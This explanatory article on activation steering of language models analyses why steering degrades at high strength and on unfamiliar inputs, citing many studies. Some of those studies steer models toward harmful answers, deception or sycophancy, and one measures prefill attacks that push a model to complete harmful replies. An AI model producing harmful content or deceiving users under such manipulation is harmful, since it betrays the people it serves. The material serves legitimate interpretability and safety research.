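# Why activation steering degrades at high strength and on unfamiliar inputs: an account in terms of signal and noise

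## What is activation steering, and in what sense is the model a channel?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the vectors the network computes as it runs. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same. With a suitable vector, the model becomes more likely to flatter, to refuse, or to talk about weddings. The method takes little compute, and researchers use it both to study models and to control them. But a vector added at low strength may do almost nothing, one added at high strength can ruin the text, and one that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

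One way to explain these failures is to treat the added vector as a signal sent through a channel that already carries other signals. This explanation requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and call its value at a given layer an activation, written h. In Llama 2 7B, a model common in the steering literature, h has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes each component as reading the stream and adding an update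 to it. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate only through it. Whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. The channel is also crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, by the paper's count, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers contain another hundred.

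Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation step (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model) rescales the activation to a fixed length. Doubling every number in h would therefore leave the component's input unchanged. The input depends on the relative sizes of the contributions to the sum.

### The steering rule and where the vector comes from

Steering intervenes at a chosen layer and replaces h by

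h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. A negative α pushes the other way. The remaining layers then process h′ exactly as they would have processed h.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a simple version called activation addition. Earlier researchers had searched for each steering vector separately by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues instead ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, normally completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love-minus-hate vector added, it declared affection. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with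 about 2% without it.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, one for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They recorded the activations at the answer letter, averaged the differences across pairs, and added the resulting vector at every token after the prompt. Taking a difference of means in this way is now the usual method for computing a steering vector.

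A toy case with three-number activations and two questions shows what the averaging does.

| | With the property | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Question 2 | (1, 5, 2) | (−1, 5, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Average | (2.5, 3, 2.5) | (0.5, 3, 2.5) | (2, 0, 0) |

The middle number depends on the question and not on the answer, so subtraction removes it. The last number varies within each pair in no consistent direction, so averaging removes it, leaving v = (2, 0, 0). With real data, this noise never cancels perfectly. If it is independent from pair to pair, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of pairs, so 400 pairs leave a twentieth of the noise in a single pair.

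Adding more pairs does not remove a feature that always accompanies the property. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations separate by answer letter for every behaviour. If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled "A", the resulting vector would therefore partly represent the letter "A".

The effects they measured varied by behaviour. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification), Llama 2 13B gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. On sycophancy questions, α = 1 slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it. They kept the range of multipliers small because both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger ones damaged free-form text.

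### Relative strength

A value of α means very little by itself. Panickssery and colleagues worked with values around 1 and 2, and Turner and colleagues describe anything under 15 as typical. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tried values up to 5,000 on a Gemma model and up to 500 on a Qwen model. Nobody should conclude that Gemma got a push thousands of times harder than Llama 2 did. The number leaves out how long v is and how long h is. Relative strength puts them back:

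ρ = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

with the double bars standing for length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the same quantity under the letter η and divides by the average activation length at the layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides by the length of the particular activation at each token, on the ground that one fixed α could be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another.

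The effect of a given α depends on the length of the activation. With α = 1, adding the toy vector (2, 0, 0) to the activation (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, gives ρ = 0.4. Adding it to (0, 30, 40), which has length 50, gives ρ = 0.04. After normalisation rescales both results to length 1, the injected component is 0.37 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

Papers differ in how they set the length of v. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves the vector at the length the averaging produced, while *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) rescales every vector to the length of the mean activation. In the layers that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers, activations average 244 to 391 in length and the difference-of-means vectors 33 to 59. Setting α to 1 there therefore gives a ρ of about 0.14 with the raw vector and 1 with a vector rescaled to the activation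 length, about a sevenfold difference.

The length of h also varies. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that it grows exponentially with depth in every model tested, at different rates even within one model family. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), it also grows with model size, yet papers conventionally report raw coefficients. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed coefficients of 8 to 14 on Llama and 200 to 1,200 on Gemma, and attributes most of the gap to how the two sets of vectors were scaled. But its steering formula divides out that scale, so a difference in activation length seems the more likely cause.

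*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends α for comparing layers of one model and ρ for comparing models. But activations grow with depth, so a fixed α gives a weaker relative push at later layers, which makes it a questionable choice for comparing layers.

Within a single layer, activation lengths usually vary little, so a fixed α gives a nearly fixed ρ. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured these lengths on question-answering text and found a standard deviation of at most 8.5% of the mean, from the fourth layer up, in its four main models. However, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much larger variation across most layers in Gemma models. The type of prompt also matters a little. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), activations on prompts for tool-using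 agents were 0.86 to 0.91 times as long as on chat prompts, so the same α gave a relative push that was 10 to 16% stronger.

### Two meanings of "off-distribution"

Discussions of why steering fails often say that something was off-distribution. The phrase covers two situations.

A prompt is an unfamiliar input if it is unlike the examples used to compute and tune the steering vector, even if it is ordinary text for the model. For instance, Raj computes a sycophancy vector from questions about language-processing research and applies it to political questions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tests steering on unfamiliar inputs by changing the prompts, for example by having the user urge the model towards the behaviour or away from it.

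On ordinary text, a network produces activations in only part of the available space, and adding a vector can push the activation h out of that part. The result is called an off-manifold activation, where the manifold is the surface on which ordinary activations are assumed to lie. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) models the spread of activations on real prompts and counts a steered activation as out of distribution when it lies farther out than 95% of them.

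*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) applies a much stricter test, whether any prompt could have produced the steered activation. It proves that, for random steering vectors and a realistically initialised model, the probability of this is zero, and it extends the result to trained models. But the result holds for weak and strong steering alike, so it cannot by itself explain why damage grows with strength; distance from the usual range has to matter too. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the farther steering moves an activation off the manifold, the less reliably the remaining layers decode it.

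An unfamiliar input and an activation outside the usual range can each occur without the other. A French contract is an unfamiliar input for a vector computed from English chat about flattery, but when α is close to zero, its activations are almost exactly what they would be without steering. A question from the vector's own dataset is a familiar input, but steering it at ρ = 10 puts its activation far outside the usual range. An experiment that steers unfamiliar prompts at high strength combines both conditions, so its results can't show which one caused the degradation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists degraded text at high strength and poor transfer to new prompts as separate problems.

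### Signal, background and interference

The channel also carries what interpretability researchers call features, which are properties of the text that the model represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this as a hypothesis. Difference-of-means steering relies on it, because adding a direction can only strengthen a feature that is stored as a direction. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) instead treats features as overlapping codes across groups of neurons.

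A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, when one feature is active, several others appear slightly active too. The networks can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from any given input and because nonlinear steps can filter out small disturbances. The paper left open how far these results carry over to large language models.

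A reader is a later part of the network that responds to a particular direction. Trained models seem to contain matched writers and readers. *Talking Heads* found features in two language models that earlier layers write into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read out.

In communication terms, the injected vector αv is the signal, and the features that the context has already placed in the stream are the background. The later layers are the receivers, and training fixed how they decode before the steering vector was chosen. Someone steering a model must therefore find a direction that the existing receivers already respond to, whereas an engineer designing a radio link can choose the code and the receiver together. The vector's length alone is not enough. When Raj replaced the learned vectors in 109 steering settings, across four models, with random vectors of equal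 length, the average shift towards the intended behaviour fell from 0.124 in probability to almost nothing.

The background is the content of the prompt, which also makes it different from the random noise in a textbook channel. Other parts of the model need it to keep the grammar correct, follow the question and recall facts.

No single paper appears to set out this whole account. Work on transformer circuits describes the residual stream as a channel, work on superposition introduces the idea of interference, and steering experiments show that relative strength matters. We combine these by inferring that a steering vector acts as one more signal sharing the residual stream with many others.

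The central point fits in one line of algebra. A reader that responds in proportion to direction r receives

r·h′ = r·h + α(r·v)

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For the reader that the steering is meant for, α(r·v) is the signal and r·h is background. For every other reader the roles are reversed: r·h carries what it needs and α(r·v) is interference. The same injection is both things at once.

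For example, let h = (0, 3, 4) and v = (2, 0, 0) again. The intended reader responds along (1, 0, 0) and receives 2α. Another reader, meant for a different feature, responds along (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a large overlap with v to keep the arithmetic easy. This reader receives 2.4 without steering and 2.4 + 1.2α with it, so at α = 2 half of its response comes from a steering vector meant for another feature.

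Raising α strengthens the signal relative to the background for the intended reader. It does not change the ratio between the wanted response and the unwanted ones, which here is 2 to 1.2 at every strength, because α multiplies both. Only a better-aimed v can improve that ratio. Actual readers do not respond in strict proportion to α, because normalisation rescales everything they receive and because in some regions, called activation plateaus, small changes to h hardly alter the output. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

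## What happens to a model's output as steering gets stronger?

To measure the effect of strength, researchers run the same prompts at several values of α and score the answers. These dose-response curves can track how strongly the intended behaviour appears, whether the text is still coherent, and how well the model does on unrelated tasks. As α rises, the intended behaviour usually becomes more common and then less common, while coherence falls. Unrelated abilities often seem to hold up at low strengths before they decline, but how well they seem to hold up depends heavily on the test.

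### The intended effect rises and then falls

One of the clearest examples is a sweep on Qwen3.5-27B by Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. To build vectors meant to make the model harmful, they fine-tuned a copy of it on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, ran both versions on the same requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added these vectors to the original model at each of layers 0 to 15 and gave it the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harmfulness and for coherence, and answers with a coherence score above 50 counted as coherent.

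| Strength (α) | Coherent answers, of 313 | Coherent and harmful | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.30 |

The number of coherent, harmful answers rose from 27 at α = 2 to a peak of 117 at α = 2.5. At α = 3, one answer opened with the same formatting marker four times in a row, and at α = 5 the answer to the same request was almost empty.

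Cao and colleagues warn against reading the drop to zero as a return to safe behaviour, because a model that prints stray markers has not refused anything. Their warning is consistent with the results for answers that were still coherent, of which 40 of 63 were harmful at α = 3, compared with one in 313 at α = 1. They also decline to infer from this sweep a universal best strength or a phase transition (an abrupt switch from one regime to another).

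The total push at α = 3 was also larger than α alone indicates, because the residual stream had received sixteen injected vectors by layer 15. In a control experiment that steered only layers 22 to 25, vectors built the same way from secure code left all 313 answers coherent at α = 3. Those vectors pointed in a different direction and may also have been shorter, so we can't tell from the control which difference mattered.

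The same rise and fall appears across many behaviours. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 behaviours, including writing in capitals, deceiving the user and impersonating Marie Curie. The experiments added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. For most behaviours, the trait score peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell as the coefficient increased, and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

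Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt told the model what to be. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. Steered answers were often about the trait instead of the user's question. If these averages include the highest coefficients in the sweep, steering at a well-chosen strength would reduce coherence and relevance less than the averages suggest.

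Results also differed by kind of behaviour. The table gives average trait scores for steering and for prompting the same Llama model.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible because a fixed vector adds the same thing at every token, while a good impersonation of Marie Curie needs different facts at different points. But the order of the categories is uncertain, because in the same study's strength sweep, personas reached some of the highest trait scores, and personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Both analyses show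 that steering performs badly on public figures.

The study also built vectors for a "vegan" persona from different numbers of examples. Those built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. The signal-and-noise account predicts this, because averaging over more examples leaves less noise for α to multiply along with the signal. Another possible explanation is that the same coefficient steered the model less strongly, since the average difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew.

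### How the text breaks down

Steered text can contain errors that are harder to notice before it turns to nonsense. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered models while they wrote summaries and found that quality fell substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. At first, the summaries included made-up facts that fit the steering, more often when the target was sentiment than when it was readability. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones.

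A fluency score can miss the early damage, because a summary with an invented fact may still read well. A short test can also miss repetition. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a malicious system prompt and tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. At the best layers, their three methods raised honesty to 62–77 out of 100 and kept coherence at 87–89. But in conversations of five or ten turns, adding a fixed vector to every token produced heavy repetition, both within answers and between turns. Methods that steered only some tokens produced much less repetition.

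The damage from strong steering also depends on the layer. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion with a fixed vector, high coefficients severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30 of 80. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a similar collapse at layer 24, near the end of a 2-billion-parameter model, and attributed it to the length of the activations there. That length was about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder.

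That explanation is incomplete. If the push grew in proportion to the activation, the relative strength ρ was the same at both layers, so ρ alone can't explain the collapse. A late injection may leave too few layers to correct it.

### What happens to unrelated abilities

Early steering papers checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and reported losses of a few points at modest strength. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench for a more realistic test of an assistant. In MT-Bench, a model writes full answers to 80 multi-turn questions on topics such as mathematics, coding and role-play, and GPT-4 grades them out of ten.

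The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat when it was steered to resist harmful requests by adding difference-of-means vectors at every token in layers 2 to 22. For each multiplier, it lists the MT-Bench score and how often a "prefill" attack succeeded. In this attack, someone writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

| Strength | MT-Bench score | Successful prefill attacks |
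|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 6.24 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% |

The last increase in steering strength, from 0.5 to 0.75, produced two thirds of the total protection and about three quarters of the total loss in quality. Stickland and colleagues compare a loss of one point on MT-Bench to roughly halving the compute used to pre-train the model.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how steering strength affects a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers commonly treat these directions as candidate features. Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range,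 which Anthropic called the "sweet spot". Anthropic was surprised that all 29 features shared it.

Steering changed other outputs even when the MMLU score held steady. Within the sweet spot, steering a feature for awareness of gender bias raised scores for age bias by 13%. Changing the steering strength of an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic tested 29 features out of millions and did not claim that the same range would hold for the rest.

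Later studies of feature steering found larger drops in performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened refusal in a small model, Phi-3 Mini, and the model's scores on factual recall and reasoning fell. The model refused none of the benchmark questions, so extra refusals could not explain the drop.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses features and their settings automatically. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles and had them answer 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. The table compares Auto Steer with a prompt asking for the same style. Behaviour and coherence are scored out of five.

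| | Prompted, 8B | Steered, 8B | Prompted, 70B | Steered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| MMLU accuracy | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

The effect on accuracy varied a great deal with the style. On the 8B model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards "educational" cut it to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Sprejer and colleagues counted a missing answer tag as a wrong answer, so some of the loss may come from broken formatting rather than failed reasoning. Because Auto Steer picks its own settings, these results cover only one setting per style and don't show how accuracy changes as steering gets stronger.

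### Why a multiple-choice score can miss damage

Steering can distort the probabilities of thousands of tokens without changing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question that asks only for a letter, because that answer depends only on which of the four letters is most probable. A written answer is easier to disrupt because the model has to choose a suitable token at every step, and each mistake becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

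Suppose steering gives every token an independent 1% chance of derailing the text. A one-letter answer then stays intact 99% of the time, and a 200-token answer only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Real errors aren't independent, since a model sometimes recovers and one bad token can make another more likely. But a small amount of damage per token can still ruin long answers while barely affecting scores based on one-letter answers.

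The difference between the two MMLU results fits this explanation. Claude 3 Sonnet kept its accuracy over a range of strengths on static multiple-choice questions, while the Llama models lost 14 to 20 points when they had to write out their reasoning. But the studies used different models, features and strengths, so the test format may not explain the gap. A cleaner experiment would give the same steered model both kinds of test. Anthropic listed its reliance on static multiple-choice questions as a limitation.

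Coherence scores have the opposite weakness, because a fluent answer can be wrong. Sprejer and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy across individual answers. On a linear fit, coherence would account for about 9% of the variation in accuracy, so neither score can replace the other.

### When stronger steering raises accuracy

Stronger steering does not always make answers worse. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to improve models' reasoning. Its method, USteer, computes a new steering direction at each token and each steered layer instead of using a fixed vector. It estimates the model's confidence by measuring how closely the current activation aligns with the output direction of the token the model favours at that point. It then calculates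 which small change to the activation would raise that estimate fastest, and moves the activation a distance α in that direction.

Liu and colleagues used steering to raise Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy from 50.9% to 54.1% on CommonsenseQA, a commonsense test, and from 34.2% to 36.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they varied the steering strength α from 0 to 0.5, accuracy on both tests rose at moderate strengths and had begun to fall by 0.5. They suggest that stronger steering distorts the model's representations and disrupts its reasoning.

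The gains are small relative to the size of the tests. With 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 2.8 percentage points either way. Five runs with random sampling at a low temperature gave a steadier result, 53.6% against 50.4%, with margins under half a point. Those margins account for random variation in the sampled answers but not in the choice of questions.

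The best strength also varied by task. For the same model, it was 0.3 on GSM8K and 0.03 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, so the best setting for GSM8K could have been ten times too strong for AQuA. Liu and colleagues also caution that the method can reinforce a wrong answer the model already favours.

These results show that adding a vector need not harm accuracy, but they don't contradict the other curves. USteer is intended to improve accuracy, which rises and then falls like the trait scores in the 50-behaviour study. When a model is steered to sound educational while it does algebra, accuracy is an unrelated ability that the vector was not chosen to improve.

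### How far to trust a language model as judge

Most of the coherence and behaviour scores above come from a language model that read the steered text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) checked how closely two such judges agree. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored output from 72 steering conditions on Gemma-2 models. They ranked the conditions similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, but one judge's scores averaged 0.22 and the other's 0.40. The ranking was therefore fairly reliable, but the scores depended on the judge.

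*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) relies on an earlier comparison between a language-model judge and five people, who each rated 30 steered texts. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports stronger agreement, about 0.70, from one annotator and 50 texts.

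Judges are more reliable on some qualities than on others. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studied language models that generate text by diffusion, human annotators accepted the judge's label 99% of the time for sentiment and 97% for topic, but only 73% for fluency. The annotators could see the judge's label when deciding whether they agreed with it, which probably raised all three figures. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that its judge agreed adequately with human readers on fluency, but less well on whether the text followed the instruction. For example, when the instruction was "Explain a belief", the judge accepted a definition of the word "belief", but the human readers did not. If other judges are as lenient, studies that rely on them will understate how often strong steering makes a model fail to follow its instructions.

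Judges' verdicts on single texts are less reliable than averages over many. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges compared steered and unsteered answers in 7,200 cases, choosing one or calling a tie, and agreed on 59.2% of them. Most conclusions about which steering method worked better held under both judges. Bas and Novak point out that judges may also favour exaggeration, because a caricature of a trait is easier to detect than a subtle version.

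Mean coherence on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 94 to 4, a drop far too large for this kind of disagreement to explain, and anyone can see the repeated markers. Comparisons between papers are much weaker evidence. Bas and Novak's coherence score of 49 for an 8B model and Herbster and colleagues' 87 to 89 for a 70B model came from different judges with different instructions, so the gap does not show that the larger model withstands steering better. Some measures don't need a judge, such as accuracy on questions with fixed answers, or cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model.

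## Why does strong steering drown out the prompt?

Normalisation fixes the length of the vector each component reads, so as the steering vector makes up more of that length, the prompt's contribution shrinks.

### Normalisation as a fixed power budget

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 apply RMSNorm before every attention and feed-forward block. As *Angular Steering* explains, this step moves every activation onto a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of dimensions, so the radius is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a fixed number learned in training. A radio transmitter with limited power has the same constraint, since more power for one signal leaves less for the others.

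The size of the loss follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the steering vector v is at right angles to the activation h. The squared length of h + αv is then ‖h‖²(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the relative strength. After rescaling, the original content of the stream, most of which comes from the prompt, keeps this share of the squared length:

prompt's share = 1 / (1 + ρ²)

Readers respond to length, not squared length, so the table also shows how strongly a reader would respond to each part if its response were proportional to length. On this scale, the response to an unsteered prompt would be 1.

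| Relative strength (ρ) | Prompt's share of squared length | Prompt as received | Steering vector as received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The steering vector barely weakens the prompt at low strength, but at high strength, increasing it further weakens the prompt more than it strengthens the steering signal. For example, going from ρ = 2 to ρ = 3 makes the steering signal about 6% stronger and the prompt about 29% weaker.

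This calculation is our own, but it agrees with an equation in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, which gives the strength needed to bring an activation to a chosen angle with the steering direction. The paper also hypothesizes that strong steering leaves the model less capacity for other information about the context.

Researchers often use strengths near the top of the table. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steered continuations of a sea story towards calm or storm, tried relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5, so the prompt still accounted for at least 80% of the squared length. But pushes at several layers add up. Sixteen injections in the same direction, each at 0.2 of the original length, give a total ρ of 3.2 and reduce the prompt's share to about 9%, if nothing else in the stream changes.

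Assuming right angles is reasonable for a random vector, whose cosine with a given activation is typically about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. A learned vector may overlap more with h, in which case it partly repeats or partly cancels what h already contains.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes an experiment that checks the arithmetic. Adding random vectors made activations 1.58 times as long. If those vectors were at right angles to the activations, the cosine between the steered and original activations should be 1/1.58, or 0.63. The measured cosine was 0.64, so the prompt accounts for about 41% of the steered activations' squared length.

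In the same experiment, subtracting one feature's direction, or a combination of features, changed the length and angle of the activations by nearly the same amounts as the random vectors did, but the outputs differed. Subtracting the single feature filled answers with remarks about strategy, while subtracting the combination produced placeholder text. The prompt's share measures how much of the prompt is left, but we can't use it to predict what replaces the rest, because that depends on which later parts of the model respond to the vector.

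The length of the steered activation also matters, even though it does not affect the next component that reads the stream. Later layers add updates to the stream, and an update of a given size has less effect when the activation is longer. But steering methods that preserve length do not automatically avoid the damage.

### A model simple enough to solve

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how α changes the output of a much simplified language model. In this model, each concept is a separate group of tokens, such as lowercase letters, uppercase letters or Greek letters. A context contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any concept. Each token has a fixed probability after any context from its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context.

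The network learns a vector for each context directly, and a single matrix converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The network has no attention, normalisation or stack of layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

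With a difference-of-means vector, steering in this model has a simple effect. It multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, and the sum runs over all tokens z′. M(z) measures how strongly the vector favours z, and equals the average log-probability of z after the examples with the concept minus the average after the examples without it. In this model, M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

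Suppose there are only three possible next words, and the vector targets joy. The word "table" has M = 0, "happy" has M = 1 and "ecstatic" has M = 2. With invented starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the formula gives these results:

| α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
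| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 97% |

The probability of "happy" rises at first and then falls, although the vector pushes towards it at every strength. A token's probability rises with α only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average increases with α. In this example it reaches 1, the M of "happy", at α = 2.25. Beyond that point, "happy" loses more probability to "ecstatic" than it gains from "table".

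Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise to a peak and then fall in this way. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower α than tokens inside it, and only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The positions of the peaks depend on context, so the best strength for one prompt may be wrong for another.

The total probability of the target concept, by contrast, always increases, following an S-shaped curve. In the example, it rises from 10% to 97%. By then a single word has 84% of the probability, and the model would probably keep repeating it. The formula is therefore one explanation for why strong steering produces repetition.

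Strong steering usually makes other concepts less likely. If a concept contains neither the most favoured nor the least favoured tokens, its probability falls to zero under extreme steering in either direction. The paper's discussion describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero. Park, Choe and Veitch had earlier predicted that the probabilities of other concepts would stay constant, under stronger assumptions that included concept directions at right angles.

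In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) give an example of steering that moves probability to an unintended token. They steered the final representation of Gemma 3 4B to change verbs into the third person, such as "maintain" to "maintains". The prompt was about what it costs taxpayers and ended with "to build and". At intermediate strengths, much of the probability went to "to" instead. The target words became the most likely only at higher strengths.

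### Why weak steering costs little

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure overall damage with cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next in the data. Lower is better. For small α, they prove that steering raises it by approximately

½ α² × Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model expects, averaged over contexts. If the vector favours all the plausible next tokens equally, the variance is zero and the steering does no damage. The damage comes from changing the balance between them.

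The formula has no term proportional to α, so at small strengths the damage grows roughly with α², and halving the strength removes about three quarters of it. Halving also loses about half of the intended effect, because the log-odds of the target concept initially change in proportion to α. This difference helps explain why there can be a steering window, and why unrelated abilities often seem to hold up at low strengths.

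An equation from Park and colleagues shows geometrically where the square comes from. When the model's probabilities match the data, the rise in cross-entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For softmax models, this divergence is the gap between a convex curve and a straight line that touches it at the unsteered activation. The two almost coincide near that point, so the gap grows slowly at first and then faster.

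### When the output stops depending on the prompt

Taimeskhanov and colleagues separately prove what happens in real transformers, which include normalisation, as α grows without limit. Each later block reads a normalised activation, which limits how much it can add to the residual stream. The injected vector αv has no such limit, so it eventually becomes much larger than both the original activation and everything the later blocks add.

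The final normalisation then rescales this sum, leaving only the direction of v. The model produces the same probabilities as decoding v alone, whatever the prompt was. In this extreme case, the prompt's share of the power budget approaches zero.

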